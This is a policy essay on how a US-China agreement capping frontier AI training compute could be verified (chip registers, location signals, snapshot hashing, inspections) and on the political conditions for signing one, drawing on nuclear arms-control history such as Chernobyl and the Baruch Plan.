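Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work can also help with the first four conditions.

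A government that wants to cheat will look for the condition that is hardest to check. If inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation of each of three conditions but only a 40 per cent chance for the fourth, they have about a 40 per cent chance of catching a government that cheats. A second method of checking the fourth condition would help a lot, while a better test of declared models would change nothing because it covers a condition that is already well checked. Two independent methods that each catch 60 per cent of violations would together catch 84 per cent (1 − 0.4^2), though methods that depend on the same insecure chip aren't independent.

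Checking declared sites, however thoroughly, cannot replace the search for undeclared ones. Either inspections or remote location signals can show where chips are. If engineers could build tamper-proof chips that block prohibited work, inspectors might not need to know where those chips were.

### How small a hidden site can be

The lower the compute threshold, the smaller the training runs that verification has to detect. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, but a training run might use only 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. One chip then does about 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a day, so a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, takes about 29,000 chip-days.

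*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts of power. The last column is based on this estimate.

| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 days | 6 MW |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1.2 MW |
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | 120 kW |
| 16 | About 5 years | 19 kW |

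About 80 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, so that is the smallest hidden site that matters today under this limit if a site can be kept secret for that long. It would fit in an ordinary building. If training methods keep getting three times as efficient each year, then in two years it would take 100 chips about a month, or 16 chips under seven months, to match what 10^24 FLOP can do today.

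Baker and colleagues designed their methods for much larger workloads, which take thousands of chips several months. Three thousand chips running for 90 days would do about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly nine times MIRI's limit. A planner who insists on 10^24 therefore can't simply adopt their conclusion that verification is achievable. If the limit were 10^26, a violator would need about 8,000 chips and nearly 10 megawatts to exceed it within a year, which is far easier to notice. But this limit would also permit training runs a hundred times larger, so the planner has to go back to the terms of the agreement and ask whether that is safe.

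### Finding the chips

**Registers and supply-chain tracking.** Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so counting can begin there. Inspectors and cameras monitor the production lines. Every firm that packages, ships or installs the chips records what it received and passed on, and the last holder has to explain any that go missing. The final owner enters each chip's serial number in a register and reports any resale. Governments can also track the few machines that can make such chips, to learn of a new factory before it opens.

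All of this uses familiar methods, and Scher and Thiergart think a register could be ready in less than a year. Chips that have already been sold are harder to register. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023. If a register missed 1 per cent of them, about 40,000 processors would be unaccounted for. Not all the processors shipped were top models, but 40,000 H100s working together could do 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. A register therefore can't be the only safeguard for chips already sold.

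**Site inspection.** Inspectors visit a declared data centre, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the register. Cameras and guarded exits show whether anyone removes chips between visits. Inspectors could start almost at once if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving chips into fewer buildings so that there are fewer places to inspect, as MIRI's draft would also do.

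**Location signals.** A server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows down the location further. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a system would take two to four years. H100s already contain the secret digital key that a chip would use to prove its identity, but nobody knows whether the key is safe from a determined government. If someone copied it, another machine could reply in the chip's place.

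**Satellites and power monitoring.** Governments can already look for construction work, cooling equipment and new power lines, then ask to inspect a suspicious building. This works much better for giant data centres than for the sites in the table. About 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts, and most computing in data centres has nothing to do with AI. From above, a 1.2-megawatt site full of AI chips looks much like any other industrial building, and a 100-chip site can't realistically be found this way. This is why Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for data centres. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement.

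*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts methods partly by whether they need the suspected country's consent. Satellites and espionage don't, so they are valuable if relations collapse, but a planner who relied on them alone would have to accept a much higher threshold.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a chip, they still can't tell by looking at it whether it is forecasting the weather or training a prohibited model. Shavit proposes recording the work as it happens. At random moments, software built into the chip would save a copy of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in its memory and compute a hash, a short code that identifies the copy. The owner would keep the copy, and the hash would stay where inspectors can find it.

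Inspectors need to examine only a sample of chips. Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 100,000 chips spend a month on the illegal part of a training run, and that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. By the end of the month, about 95 per cent (1 − e^−3) of those 1,000 chips hold at least one snapshot from the run. A chip picked at random from the whole country therefore has just under a 1 per cent chance of exposing the run, and inspectors who check 240 chips have about a 90 per cent chance of finding it.

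Repeating this every month means checking about 2,900 chips a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 a year, so three inspectors would be enough. If the same 1,000 chips were hidden among 10 million worldwide, it would take nearly 300 inspectors, close to the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

These numbers are encouraging, but they apply only to registered chips that carry the recording software. Also, a snapshot from before the run reaches the limit isn't evidence of a violation, because the owner might have stopped there. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. Inspectors can correct for this by treating half the limit as their trigger.

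Inspectors can use a fingerprint only if they know which training run produced it. The owner therefore keeps a transcript of the run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy at the start of each, and check whether the result is close to the copy at the end. They can't expect an exact match, because small hardware differences add up.

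Re-running 1 per cent of a 10^24 FLOP run takes about 290 chip-days, or ten chips for a month. If an owner had invented 5 per cent of the intervals, a sample of 60 would include at least one invented interval about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95^60). The check might still fail to recognise it. Researchers have shown that early versions of this technique accept some false transcripts, and Shavit left the design of a reliable version as an open problem. Researchers have run experiments, but no system is ready for use between governments. Scher and Thiergart estimate that getting one ready would take one to five years.

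An accurate transcript doesn't show that the chips did nothing else, so the verifier adds up the declared work and compares it with what the chips could have done. The totals can differ even when the owner is honest, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared as 10^25 FLOP uses 1.5 × 10^25, and the difference is five times MIRI's limit for a whole training run. Baker and colleagues propose sensors for power and other physical signals to narrow the gap, but they expect sizeable margins of error to remain.

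Baker and colleagues would also place separate devices on the connections between chips to sample the data passing through. Software would compare the samples with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the most thorough version, which is still an idea, requires redesigning the hardware around the chips.

**Limits on wiring.** A large training run needs fast connections among thousands of chips, whereas a group of perhaps 128 can answer users' questions with little contact with other groups. Inspectors could check, without seeing any code, that each group has fast internal links and only slow external ones. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible in under a year with existing equipment. But at the speed used above, 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP by themselves in about seven and a half months. Wiring limits are therefore a promising way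 to enforce a high threshold, but not one as low as MIRI's.

Neither reading the code nor switching the chips off needs new technology. Inspectors who read the code as it runs can see what the chips are doing, provided they know it is the real code. A data centre that is switched off can't train AI models, but people also lose any useful services it provided.

### Checking without taking secrets

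The secrets most at risk from inspectors are an AI company's weights and training methods, which are worth billions of dollars and may be considered military secrets by a government. One solution is a small data centre that neither side has to take on trust. The verifier supplies and guards the machines inside. The country under inspection controls the building, searches people as they leave, and limits what information comes out. The country brings in its weights and transcripts, the inspectors' programs test them, and only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" leaves. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues pair a data centre of this kind with simple checking devices installed in ordinary data centres. They think serious work could make AI in data centres verifiable within a few years.

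The hardest part is trusting the chips in the shared data centre. American and Chinese officials would each worry that the other's suppliers had altered the design. Scher and Thiergart say that building that trust might take years of joint work, although several layers of ordinary security might be enough.

Confidential Computing could do a similar job on the chips themselves. It is a set of hardware features meant to let an approved program use encrypted data that nobody can read or copy. Nvidia and other companies already sell versions, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot test with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But commercial products may not be secure against a government that owns the machine, even if they keep out ordinary criminals. Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technology of this type in 2024. Repairing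 a hardware flaw can mean replacing the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Engineers might make more progress by putting a simpler, secure processor next to each AI chip and sealing both in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take one to three years, compared with two to five years for new AI chips with the same protection built in.

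If an agreement has to start before the verification technology is ready, giving inspectors greater access can make up for what is missing. The less secure the technology, the more the inspectors have to see. They could, for example, read sensitive code but live at the site, with restricted contact with home, until what they had learned was out of date. Whether a government would accept this is a political question.

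### What insiders can reveal

Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work as three separate layers of verification, and all three are already used to enforce other rules. A whistleblower programme for AI might let employees see some of what their employer had declared, so they could spot a lie, and give them regular private meetings with the verifier. Rewards and protection from retaliation would encourage them to speak. In interviews, inspectors ask staff an agreed set of narrow questions and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

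Large projects are vulnerable to leaks. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 per cent. For a team of 30, it would be 26 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, and people in a secret government project would be carefully chosen and watched, so the real figure might be much lower. AI systems that write code and run experiments also reduce the number of people a project needs. Baker and colleagues describe methods that rely on insiders as relatively simple but of unclear effectiveness, which seems fair. Still, insiders are among the few sources that could reveal a 100-chip site.

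### How much is ready

The times below are Scher and Thiergart's rough estimates from November 2024, except for the last two rows, which rely on Baker and colleagues. "Exists" means that people use the method somewhere, though not necessarily in an AI agreement.

| Method | State of development | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and on-site counts | Exists | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Exists | Under 1 year |
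| Limits on wiring | Idea that uses existing equipment | Under 1 year |
| Recognising approved work from power and network patterns | Research prototypes, not tested against a government that cheats | Under 2 years, with temporary access to code |
| Location signals | Parts exist | 2–4 years |
| Re-running samples | Research prototypes | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Early designs | 1–3 years |
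| AI chips with strong built-in protection | Weaker versions exist | 2–5 years |
| Devices that monitor data between chips | Idea | No estimate |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Exists | Little preparation |

The estimates count from when serious work begins, so they don't shrink as time passes without it. In July 2025 Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems they listed were getting little or no attention. They mention $4.1 million in grants for secure add-on hardware in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for related work announced the next year, both tiny sums compared with the cost of a single large data centre.

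An agreement signed now would therefore have to rely on inspectors, registers, wiring limits, insiders and spies. Scher and Thiergart think that could work if governments wanted it badly enough. Their claim is believable for large declared data centres, but much weaker for a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP, because governments would first have to find almost every existing chip.

### What these methods would miss

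Distributed training, which spreads one training run across separate sites, weakens any rule that exempts small data centres. Developers already train some models in more than one data centre, and researchers are reducing how much the sites have to communicate. The usual answer is to track chips wherever they are and monitor smaller sites, which subjects more harmless users to inspection. If people could train a model on large numbers of home computers, chip tracking would be little use, although a project with so many participants would be hard to keep secret.

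A limit on training does not cover how people use finished models. To control use as well, a verifier would have to know about every working copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights in a few very secure data centres and closely monitoring those centres. Building security that can keep out the most capable governments may take years.

Research on better methods may need few chips or none. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, and examines how states could verify limits on research. Scher and Thiergart mention tracking the hundreds or thousands of specialists able to contribute to the most advanced AI, but surveillance threatens scientists' privacy and would still reveal little about what they were thinking. Limits on AI in mobile devices such as weapons would also be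 hard to verify, because governments are unlikely to allow detailed inspection of their weapons.

Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably can't keep AI below a fixed level of ability forever. They see verification as a way to supervise the most advanced systems while others prepare defences, a much more modest aim than the halt in MIRI's draft. Scher and Thiergart say that designing checks now to withstand superintelligent AI is probably futile, so the checks have to work before such a system exists.

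### Lessons from nuclear verification

Nuclear inspectors face a problem much like the one with AI chips. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to establish how people use them. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, compare their measurements with the country's records, and use seals and cameras between visits.

For many years, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it near buildings the agency had been visiting. In 1997 the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and more information in countries that accept it. The lesson for AI is that inspectors should give as much attention to searching for undeclared chips as to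 testing at declared sites. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, so an AI inspectorate would probably need their help too.

AI training is harder to verify after the fact than uranium enrichment. Enrichment can leave particles that inspectors find months later by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A finished training run leaves no such residue on the chips, and its owner can delete the files. Unless someone recorded the run at the time, it may be impossible to reconstruct what happened. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, AI is among the harder things to verify, but verification is still possible.

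Rival governments have solved technical disputes about verification by working on them together. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty took 16 years to enter into force, largely because the two countries disagreed about how to measure the size of each other's explosions. Estimates from seismic waves depend on the rock at the test site, and some American officials suspected that Soviet tests exceeded the limit. The Reagan administration preferred to put a cable in the ground near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it.

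Scientists outside government made some of the early progress. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences arranged for American researchers to set up seismometers near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. In 1988 the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, which compared the cable method with seismic measurements. Soviet specialists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American specialists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. The two countries signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

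The experiment gave both sides shared data and practical experience, where before they had argued about whether measurement was possible. It didn't create the political wish for an agreement, since relations were already improving. An AI version could use two modest training runs, one American and one Chinese, with nothing secret in the code. Each side would declare its run, and the other would try to confirm the amount of computing used and detect a deliberate discrepancy. This would test the re-running and accounting methods on which the technical schemes depend. It would provide little evidence about whether hidden sites could be found, just as measuring two announced explosions provided little evidence about whether a secret one could be detected.

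## Working back to the political conditions for signing

Verification lets the United States and China each check whether the other is keeping an agreement, but it gives neither a reason to sign one. To find such reasons, a planner imagines the day they sign and asks what must already be true.

Both governments must want the agreement more than they want to keep racing. Their leaders are unlikely to want it unless they think the race endangers their own country, or the other side offers them something valuable enough to make up for stopping. They also have to get the agreement past people at home who would lose by it. And because leaders seldom attend to one problem for long, someone must have a text ready while they are willing to negotiate. That gives four conditions:

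1. Leaders believe the risk.
2. Each government prefers the agreement to racing.
3. Leaders can win over, outvote or compensate their opponents at home.
4. A text is ready when the chance comes.

Believing the risk doesn't guarantee a preference for the agreement, because the trust dilemma remains.

Opponents at home have different powers in the two countries. In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block it. A president can make a less formal agreement instead, but the next president can drop it, as Donald Trump did in 2018 with the Iranian nuclear deal. Technology companies can also spend heavily on opposition. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, cites a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels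 alone rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million. China's leaders face no comparable vote, but companies and local officials there could undermine an agreement after it is signed, as the red-teaming of *A Narrow Path* suggested.

### The risk awareness moment

Oliver Guest, who proposed the CHARTS agreement on large training runs, uses the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which concern about extreme AI risk is so high in some group that extreme measures become possible, though not certain. The group might be a country's policy elite, its general public or the staff of the leading AI companies. Extreme measures are ones that people had considered unthinkable or that cost a great deal.

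Many people instead use the term "warning shot", meaning an event that alerts the world to a worse danger ahead. Guest prefers his own term because it leaves open what changes people's minds and how quickly. A frightening malfunction could change minds, but so could a speech by an influential person or a slow build-up of worrying news. A planner who watches only for a disaster might miss the chance.

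Guest thinks CHARTS would almost certainly (about 90 per cent) require such a moment among the policy elite of at least one of the two countries, and probably among the public of one as well. Weaker measures might not, because a government could regulate some training runs or control who gets chips for ordinary reasons of national competition.

Even after a risk awareness moment, governments may fail to agree on inspections, or people may decide that the benefits of AI justify the danger. The moment may also never come if AI advances faster than opinion changes. Campaigners can try to bring it forward by raising the alarm, but this could backfire. A government that hears AI will soon be immensely powerful and dangerous may remember only that it will be powerful, and so have a new reason to start a crash programme.

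### Paying an unconvinced government

Guest thinks a risk awareness moment in either country might be enough, because the worried government could offer side-payments (compensation on other issues) in return for the other government's agreement.

The two-state game from the discussion of treaties shows how this could work. Suppose one government believes the high-risk figures and the other believes the low-risk ones. Without an agreement both race, and the worried government expects a payoff of −1.7. If both hold back it gets 1, so it would pay up to 2.7 for mutual restraint. The unworried government also prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race (1 against 0.1), but it could gain 0.5 more by cheating and racing alone. If the worried government paid it slightly more than 0.5, and stopped paying as soon as it cheated, the unworried government would no longer gain by cheating. The worried government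 would still be far better off than in a mutual race.

The payment needed rises steeply with the value the unworried government places on winning alone. If that value is 10 instead of 2, racing alone is worth 9.1 to it, and the payment would have to exceed 8.1, which is more than the worried government would give. This could easily happen, because people who don't fear superintelligence often expect a great deal from it.

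The form of a side-payment matters too. China would like advanced chips, but more chips would make it better able to race unless they went into monitored data centres. Side-payments can also make a deal harder to win support for at home, even as they make a foreign government more willing to sign. An American president who sent China money or technology to secure an AI agreement would give opponents in the Senate an easy line of attack.

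Guest expects payments may not have to be the only inducement to sign, because the two countries would probably become alarmed at around the same time. People in both would see the same accident or read the same publication, and alarm in one country would give the other evidence of the danger.

### Who negotiates with whom

Guest compared four formats for bringing the United States and China into an agreement like CHARTS.

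| Format | How it would work | Guest's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step | The United States and its main allies settle informally what they want, then negotiate with China | About 50 per cent likely to be the most achievable |
| Bilateral | The United States and China negotiate alone | About 30 per cent likely to be the most achievable |
| Double treaty | The United States and its allies sign a treaty, then convert it into one between their bloc and China | Probably harder than two-step |
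| Led by third countries | Other countries make an agreement that influences the United States and China | Unlikely to work |

He holds these views loosely, and says that three more months of thought might move either percentage by 15 points. He favours the two-step format mainly because he thinks China wouldn't want an agreement that left out American allies able to build advanced AI, such as the United Kingdom. A double treaty would also bring in the allies, but treaties are harder to make than informal understandings, and Chinese leaders might find a double treaty a greater affront to their prestige. Third countries have no good way to make either power join against its interests, and if both powers thought an agreement served their interests, they could make it themselves.

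The choice between the first two formats depends on how far the United States and its allies can act as one party. Such unity has become harder to assume since Guest wrote in 2023. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the transatlantic alliance as turning from shared democratic principles towards exchanges of economic benefits. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that Washington is now unwilling to make even fairly minor concessions to its allies. Bilateral talks therefore look more promising than in 2023. The allies would still have to join soon afterwards, because some of them make the machines that chip factories depend on.

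### Would a disaster produce a treaty?

The historical record is mixed on whether serious and visible harm leads governments to act together. Many people who work on AI governance expect that it will in the case of AI.

| Event | What followed internationally | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A US-Soviet hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within a year | Two governments could settle the first steps between them |
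| Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979 | No treaty, but a voluntary programme of safety reviews | Very little radiation escaped, and the United States could correct its own rules |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Institutions, substitutes and political support were largely in place |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | Two binding conventions within five months | Fallout crossed borders, and the IAEA could draft quickly |
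| SARS outbreak, 2003 | Revised health regulations, 2005 | Governments worked within an existing framework |
| COVID-19 pandemic | A pandemic treaty adopted in 2025, without the United States | Rivalry and a dispute over the virus's origin got in the way |

Chernobyl comes closest to what people hope for. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation, and the Soviet government acknowledged the accident only under Swedish pressure. The IAEA could respond quickly because the Soviet Union was already a member, both Cold War blocs trusted its experts, and its staff knew how to write treaties. Without the agency, governments would first have had to agree on who should host treaty talks.

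But the two conventions required little of the countries that signed them. They covered warning other countries of a nuclear accident and helping them afterwards, and they didn't limit anyone's reactors. They filled the gap in the law that the accident had exposed. If an AI disaster had a similar effect, the result might be a duty to report dangerous incidents, which would be much less demanding than a cap on training compute.

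The Montreal Protocol did restrict valuable products, but the ozone hole was only the last of several things that led countries to sign it. Scientists proposed the theory of ozone depletion in 1974, and the chemical industry fought regulation for a decade. By the mid-1980s the manufacturer DuPont had developed substitutes it could sell at a profit, and it changed sides. George Shultz, the American secretary of state, found the science convincing and pressed for a strong treaty within an administration that generally disliked regulation. No leading AI company has an equally profitable substitute for its most capable general models, though safe specialised systems might eventually become one.

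Small shocks can also help later ones have an effect. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up a body through which plants inspected and compared one another. After Chernobyl, it became the model for an international association of operators.

In a comparison of such cases, treaties were more likely to follow when five conditions were met: an institution that could bring governments together, clear evidence of the cause, harm across borders, political interests that favoured cooperation, and a ready solution. The list is useful for planning but is a weak basis for prediction, because it comes from a few well-known cases and "political interests that favoured cooperation" nearly restates the result. A disaster is also not necessary, since governments negotiated the treaties on Antarctica and outer space without one.

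AI meets these conditions poorly. If an AI system brought down an electricity grid, investigators might argue for months about whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or an attacker. AI also has no institution with the IAEA's mix of technical expertise and ability to bring rivals together.

### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that it may take a crisis to break the deadlock, and ask how governments should prepare for one. They described the deadlock in March 2026, before the AI incidents and the US-Chinese summit later that year.

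They see little reason for the United States to accept international limits on an industry it can regulate by itself. They think China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Smaller powers want investment and access to technology more than strict rules. International bodies lack enforcement power, and the need for consensus at the United Nations tends to weaken texts. Engineers can do more about the Chinese objection than about the other obstacles, for instance with jointly secured data centres.

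The paper compares three crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, all the major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the damage spread, and central banks already had the means to intervene. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules on bank capital. In 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. The United Kingdom made reforms afterwards, but little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared plan. COVID-19 was far more destructive, but governments quarrelled over its origin and competed for vaccines.

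The financial crisis is weaker evidence than it looks that an AI accident would lead to an international agreement. Basel III, which followed the crisis, requires banks to hold more capital, but it didn't require any government to give up a technology it hoped would make it dominant. An AI accident might also harm one country much more than another, and the less damaged country could then see a chance to pull ahead.

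The main recommendations are:

- draft agreements in advance, in parts that governments can adopt separately, with "red lines" for unacceptable risks
- give AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, and set out beforehand what triggers emergency powers and who oversees them
- build shutdown switches, and mechanisms that interrupt a model when it produces dangerous output
- set up emergency channels between governments and direct contacts between experts
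- have companies share more of what they know about failures
- practise identifying and explaining the cause of a crisis.

Governments have prepared in this way before. A complete American-led draft on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial chemicals, existed years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol in 2016.

Wilkinson and colleagues recommend forming rapid-response teams from the safety institutes of allied countries, building on groups such as the G7. This is practical but would be of limited use for a US-Chinese agreement, because China would be outside the teams and might reject their conclusions about a disputed incident. A joint investigation, or at least an agreed way to share evidence, would do more to establish a clear cause.

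### Leicht's objection

Leicht thinks no set of terms would now satisfy both Washington and Beijing, and that better drafting can't create one. He thinks much work on AI treaties is wrong to assume that the great powers have a coordination problem, in which their interests are complicated but compatible and a clever enough design should satisfy them all.

His main example is the Washington Naval Treaty. The race to build warships continued after the First World War, despite its great cost and years of good arguments for ending it. Governments agreed to stop only in 1922, when the political incentives had changed because Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more naval power.

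Leicht finds no such change in AI. If American politicians wanted to alter how companies build AI, they could do most of it through domestic law. Governments also disagree about how important AI is. When the United States announced a plan to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, Leicht expected the countries in the lower tiers to bargain hard. He takes their mild response as evidence that their diplomats hadn't grasped what was at stake.

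Diplomacy also moves slowly compared with AI. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation about consumer markets. When AI became politically important, heads of government took over from the technical officials, reopened settled questions and nearly let the law fail. The same could happen to negotiators who start with deepfakes and finish with superintelligence.

Leicht therefore expects narrow deals in reaction to events, such as a cyberattack or the spread of a dangerous system to a rogue state. He points to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country and which the United States, China and Russia all supported.

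He makes a good case against expecting a broad AI institution soon. His alternative, narrow deals, is less reassuring for people who fear losing control of superintelligence, because a reaction to that loss could come too late. Such deals would help only if smaller shocks came first and governments drew the right conclusion from them. Deliberate work can also change incentives. DuPont's changed when its researchers found substitutes, and better verification could make an agreement easier to accept for a government that wants to protect its secrets.

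Whether governments act on a change in incentives also depends on preparation. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 with a plan that named the ships each leading naval power would scrap. Delegates signed the treaty less than three months later. Leicht himself wants experts to keep proposals "in the drawer", written so that leaders at a late-night crisis meeting can take some parts and leave others.

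Several draft AI treaties already exist. The annotated treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It* is detailed, but its parts depend heavily on one another. Scholefield and colleagues combine measures that governments could carry out immediately with a structure that they can adapt later, which is closer to what governments could use in a hurried meeting. A chip register or a duty to report incidents would also be worth adopting on its own. A strict training limit depends on verification, so preparing for one means setting up inspectorates and chip registers as well as writing the text.

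### The Baruch Plan

The 1946 attempt to control nuclear weapons failed even though governments had a detailed text ready and the destruction of two cities had shown everyone the danger. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the attempt for lessons about technologies such as AI.

The first version was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other experts prepared for the State Department. They believed inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a UN authority that would own all uranium and other bomb material, from the mine onwards, and run every activity with military uses. Countries could still operate power stations under licence. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if it collapsed no country would be left with all of them. The United States would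 hand over its bombs and factories in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness rather than immediate punishment, and so depended on American and Soviet cooperation.

Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made the plan harsher. He presented it on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko offered a different plan.

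| Question | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| What happens first? | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban, and the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months |
| Who controls dangerous facilities? | An international authority | National governments |
| How are violators punished? | Swiftly, possibly by atomic attack | Under each country's own laws |
| Does the Security Council veto apply? | No | Yes |

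Each plan required the other side to take the first big risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed secret information while the United States kept its bombs and could still abandon the process with little harm to itself. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed almost at once. The two sides also argued at length about the veto, although it probably made little difference, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war.

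In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and their mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up hope of an agreement, and both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Neither stopped its bomb programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

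Belief in the danger and a finished text were therefore not enough, because neither government preferred the other's terms to going on alone. This supports Leicht's argument. A gentler American offer might have removed an excuse for refusing, but it probably wouldn't have changed the result.

The episode also shows how quickly an extreme idea can become official policy. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States formally proposed giving up its atomic monopoly to an international body. Many people supported the idea, but not strongly, and not all of them were idealists. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, took a hard line until he found that the bomb wasn't helping him negotiate with the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe think support from people like him may be crucial, so an AI agreement needs arguments that appeal to officials who care mainly about national power.

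The order of steps would matter for AI too. A chip register requires China to reveal where its computing power is, and that list would be as valuable to American generals as the Soviet survey. Giving all parties the same deadline helps, as MIRI's draft does for declaring large clusters. The dispute over the veto has also returned. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China vetoes, while *If Anyone Builds It* proposes majority rule for inspections, which is closer to Baruch's position.

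The comparison has limits. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Private companies develop most AI, knowledge of how to build it is widespread, and compliance is harder to check than with nuclear weapons. Once a country can be sure of retaliating after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. On the other hand, the United States and China know more about each other than the great powers of 1946 did, and their economic systems are less opposed.

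After the Baruch Plan failed, the UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. The IAEA, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the agency the plan had proposed. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that targeted, partial enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, but cites the later SALT agreements, in which the US and the Soviet Union limited some of their nuclear forces, as encouraging. The first of these agreements came in 1972, 26 years after Baruch's speech, when each side already had thousands of warheads.

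## Estimating whether an agreement is likely and what would raise the odds

A list of conditions doesn't show how likely an agreement is. To estimate that, a planner gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the results. Four steps are enough for an agreement to limit dangerous AI training:

P(effective agreement in time) = P(A) × P(N given A) × P(S given A and N) × P(E given A, N and S)

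- A is awareness. A risk awareness moment has happened, so drastic measures have become possible.
- N is serious negotiation. The United States and China negotiate in such a way that they would eventually agree if nothing cut the talks short.
- S is signature in time. They sign before the point of no return.
- E is effectiveness. The states that matter join, the agreement changes what they do, and others can check that they comply.

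Ordinary talks don't meet this definition of serious negotiation. American and Chinese officials discussed AI risk in Geneva in 2024. Seth Center, who led the American delegation, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that his side took the task seriously while the Chinese side played for geopolitical advantage. This is only one side's account, but if it is right, the talks don't count. The UN negotiations over the Baruch Plan wouldn't count either, because they were largely propaganda.

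S depends only on time because the definition of negotiation already includes a willingness to finish. A forecaster who counts any talks as negotiation needs another term for the chance that the talks break down.

### Guest's forecast

In 2023, Oliver Guest made the most detailed forecast of the middle of this chain, for his proposed CHARTS agreement on large training runs. He assumed that risk awareness moments had happened among the policy elites and the public of both the United States and China, and that people working to reduce AI risk were pushing hard for the agreement. On those assumptions, he gave a 60 per cent chance that the United States and some allies would informally agree on what they wanted from China. If they did, he gave a 70 per cent chance that serious negotiations with China would follow. The overall chance of serious negotiations is therefore 42 per cent, which he rounded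 to about 40.

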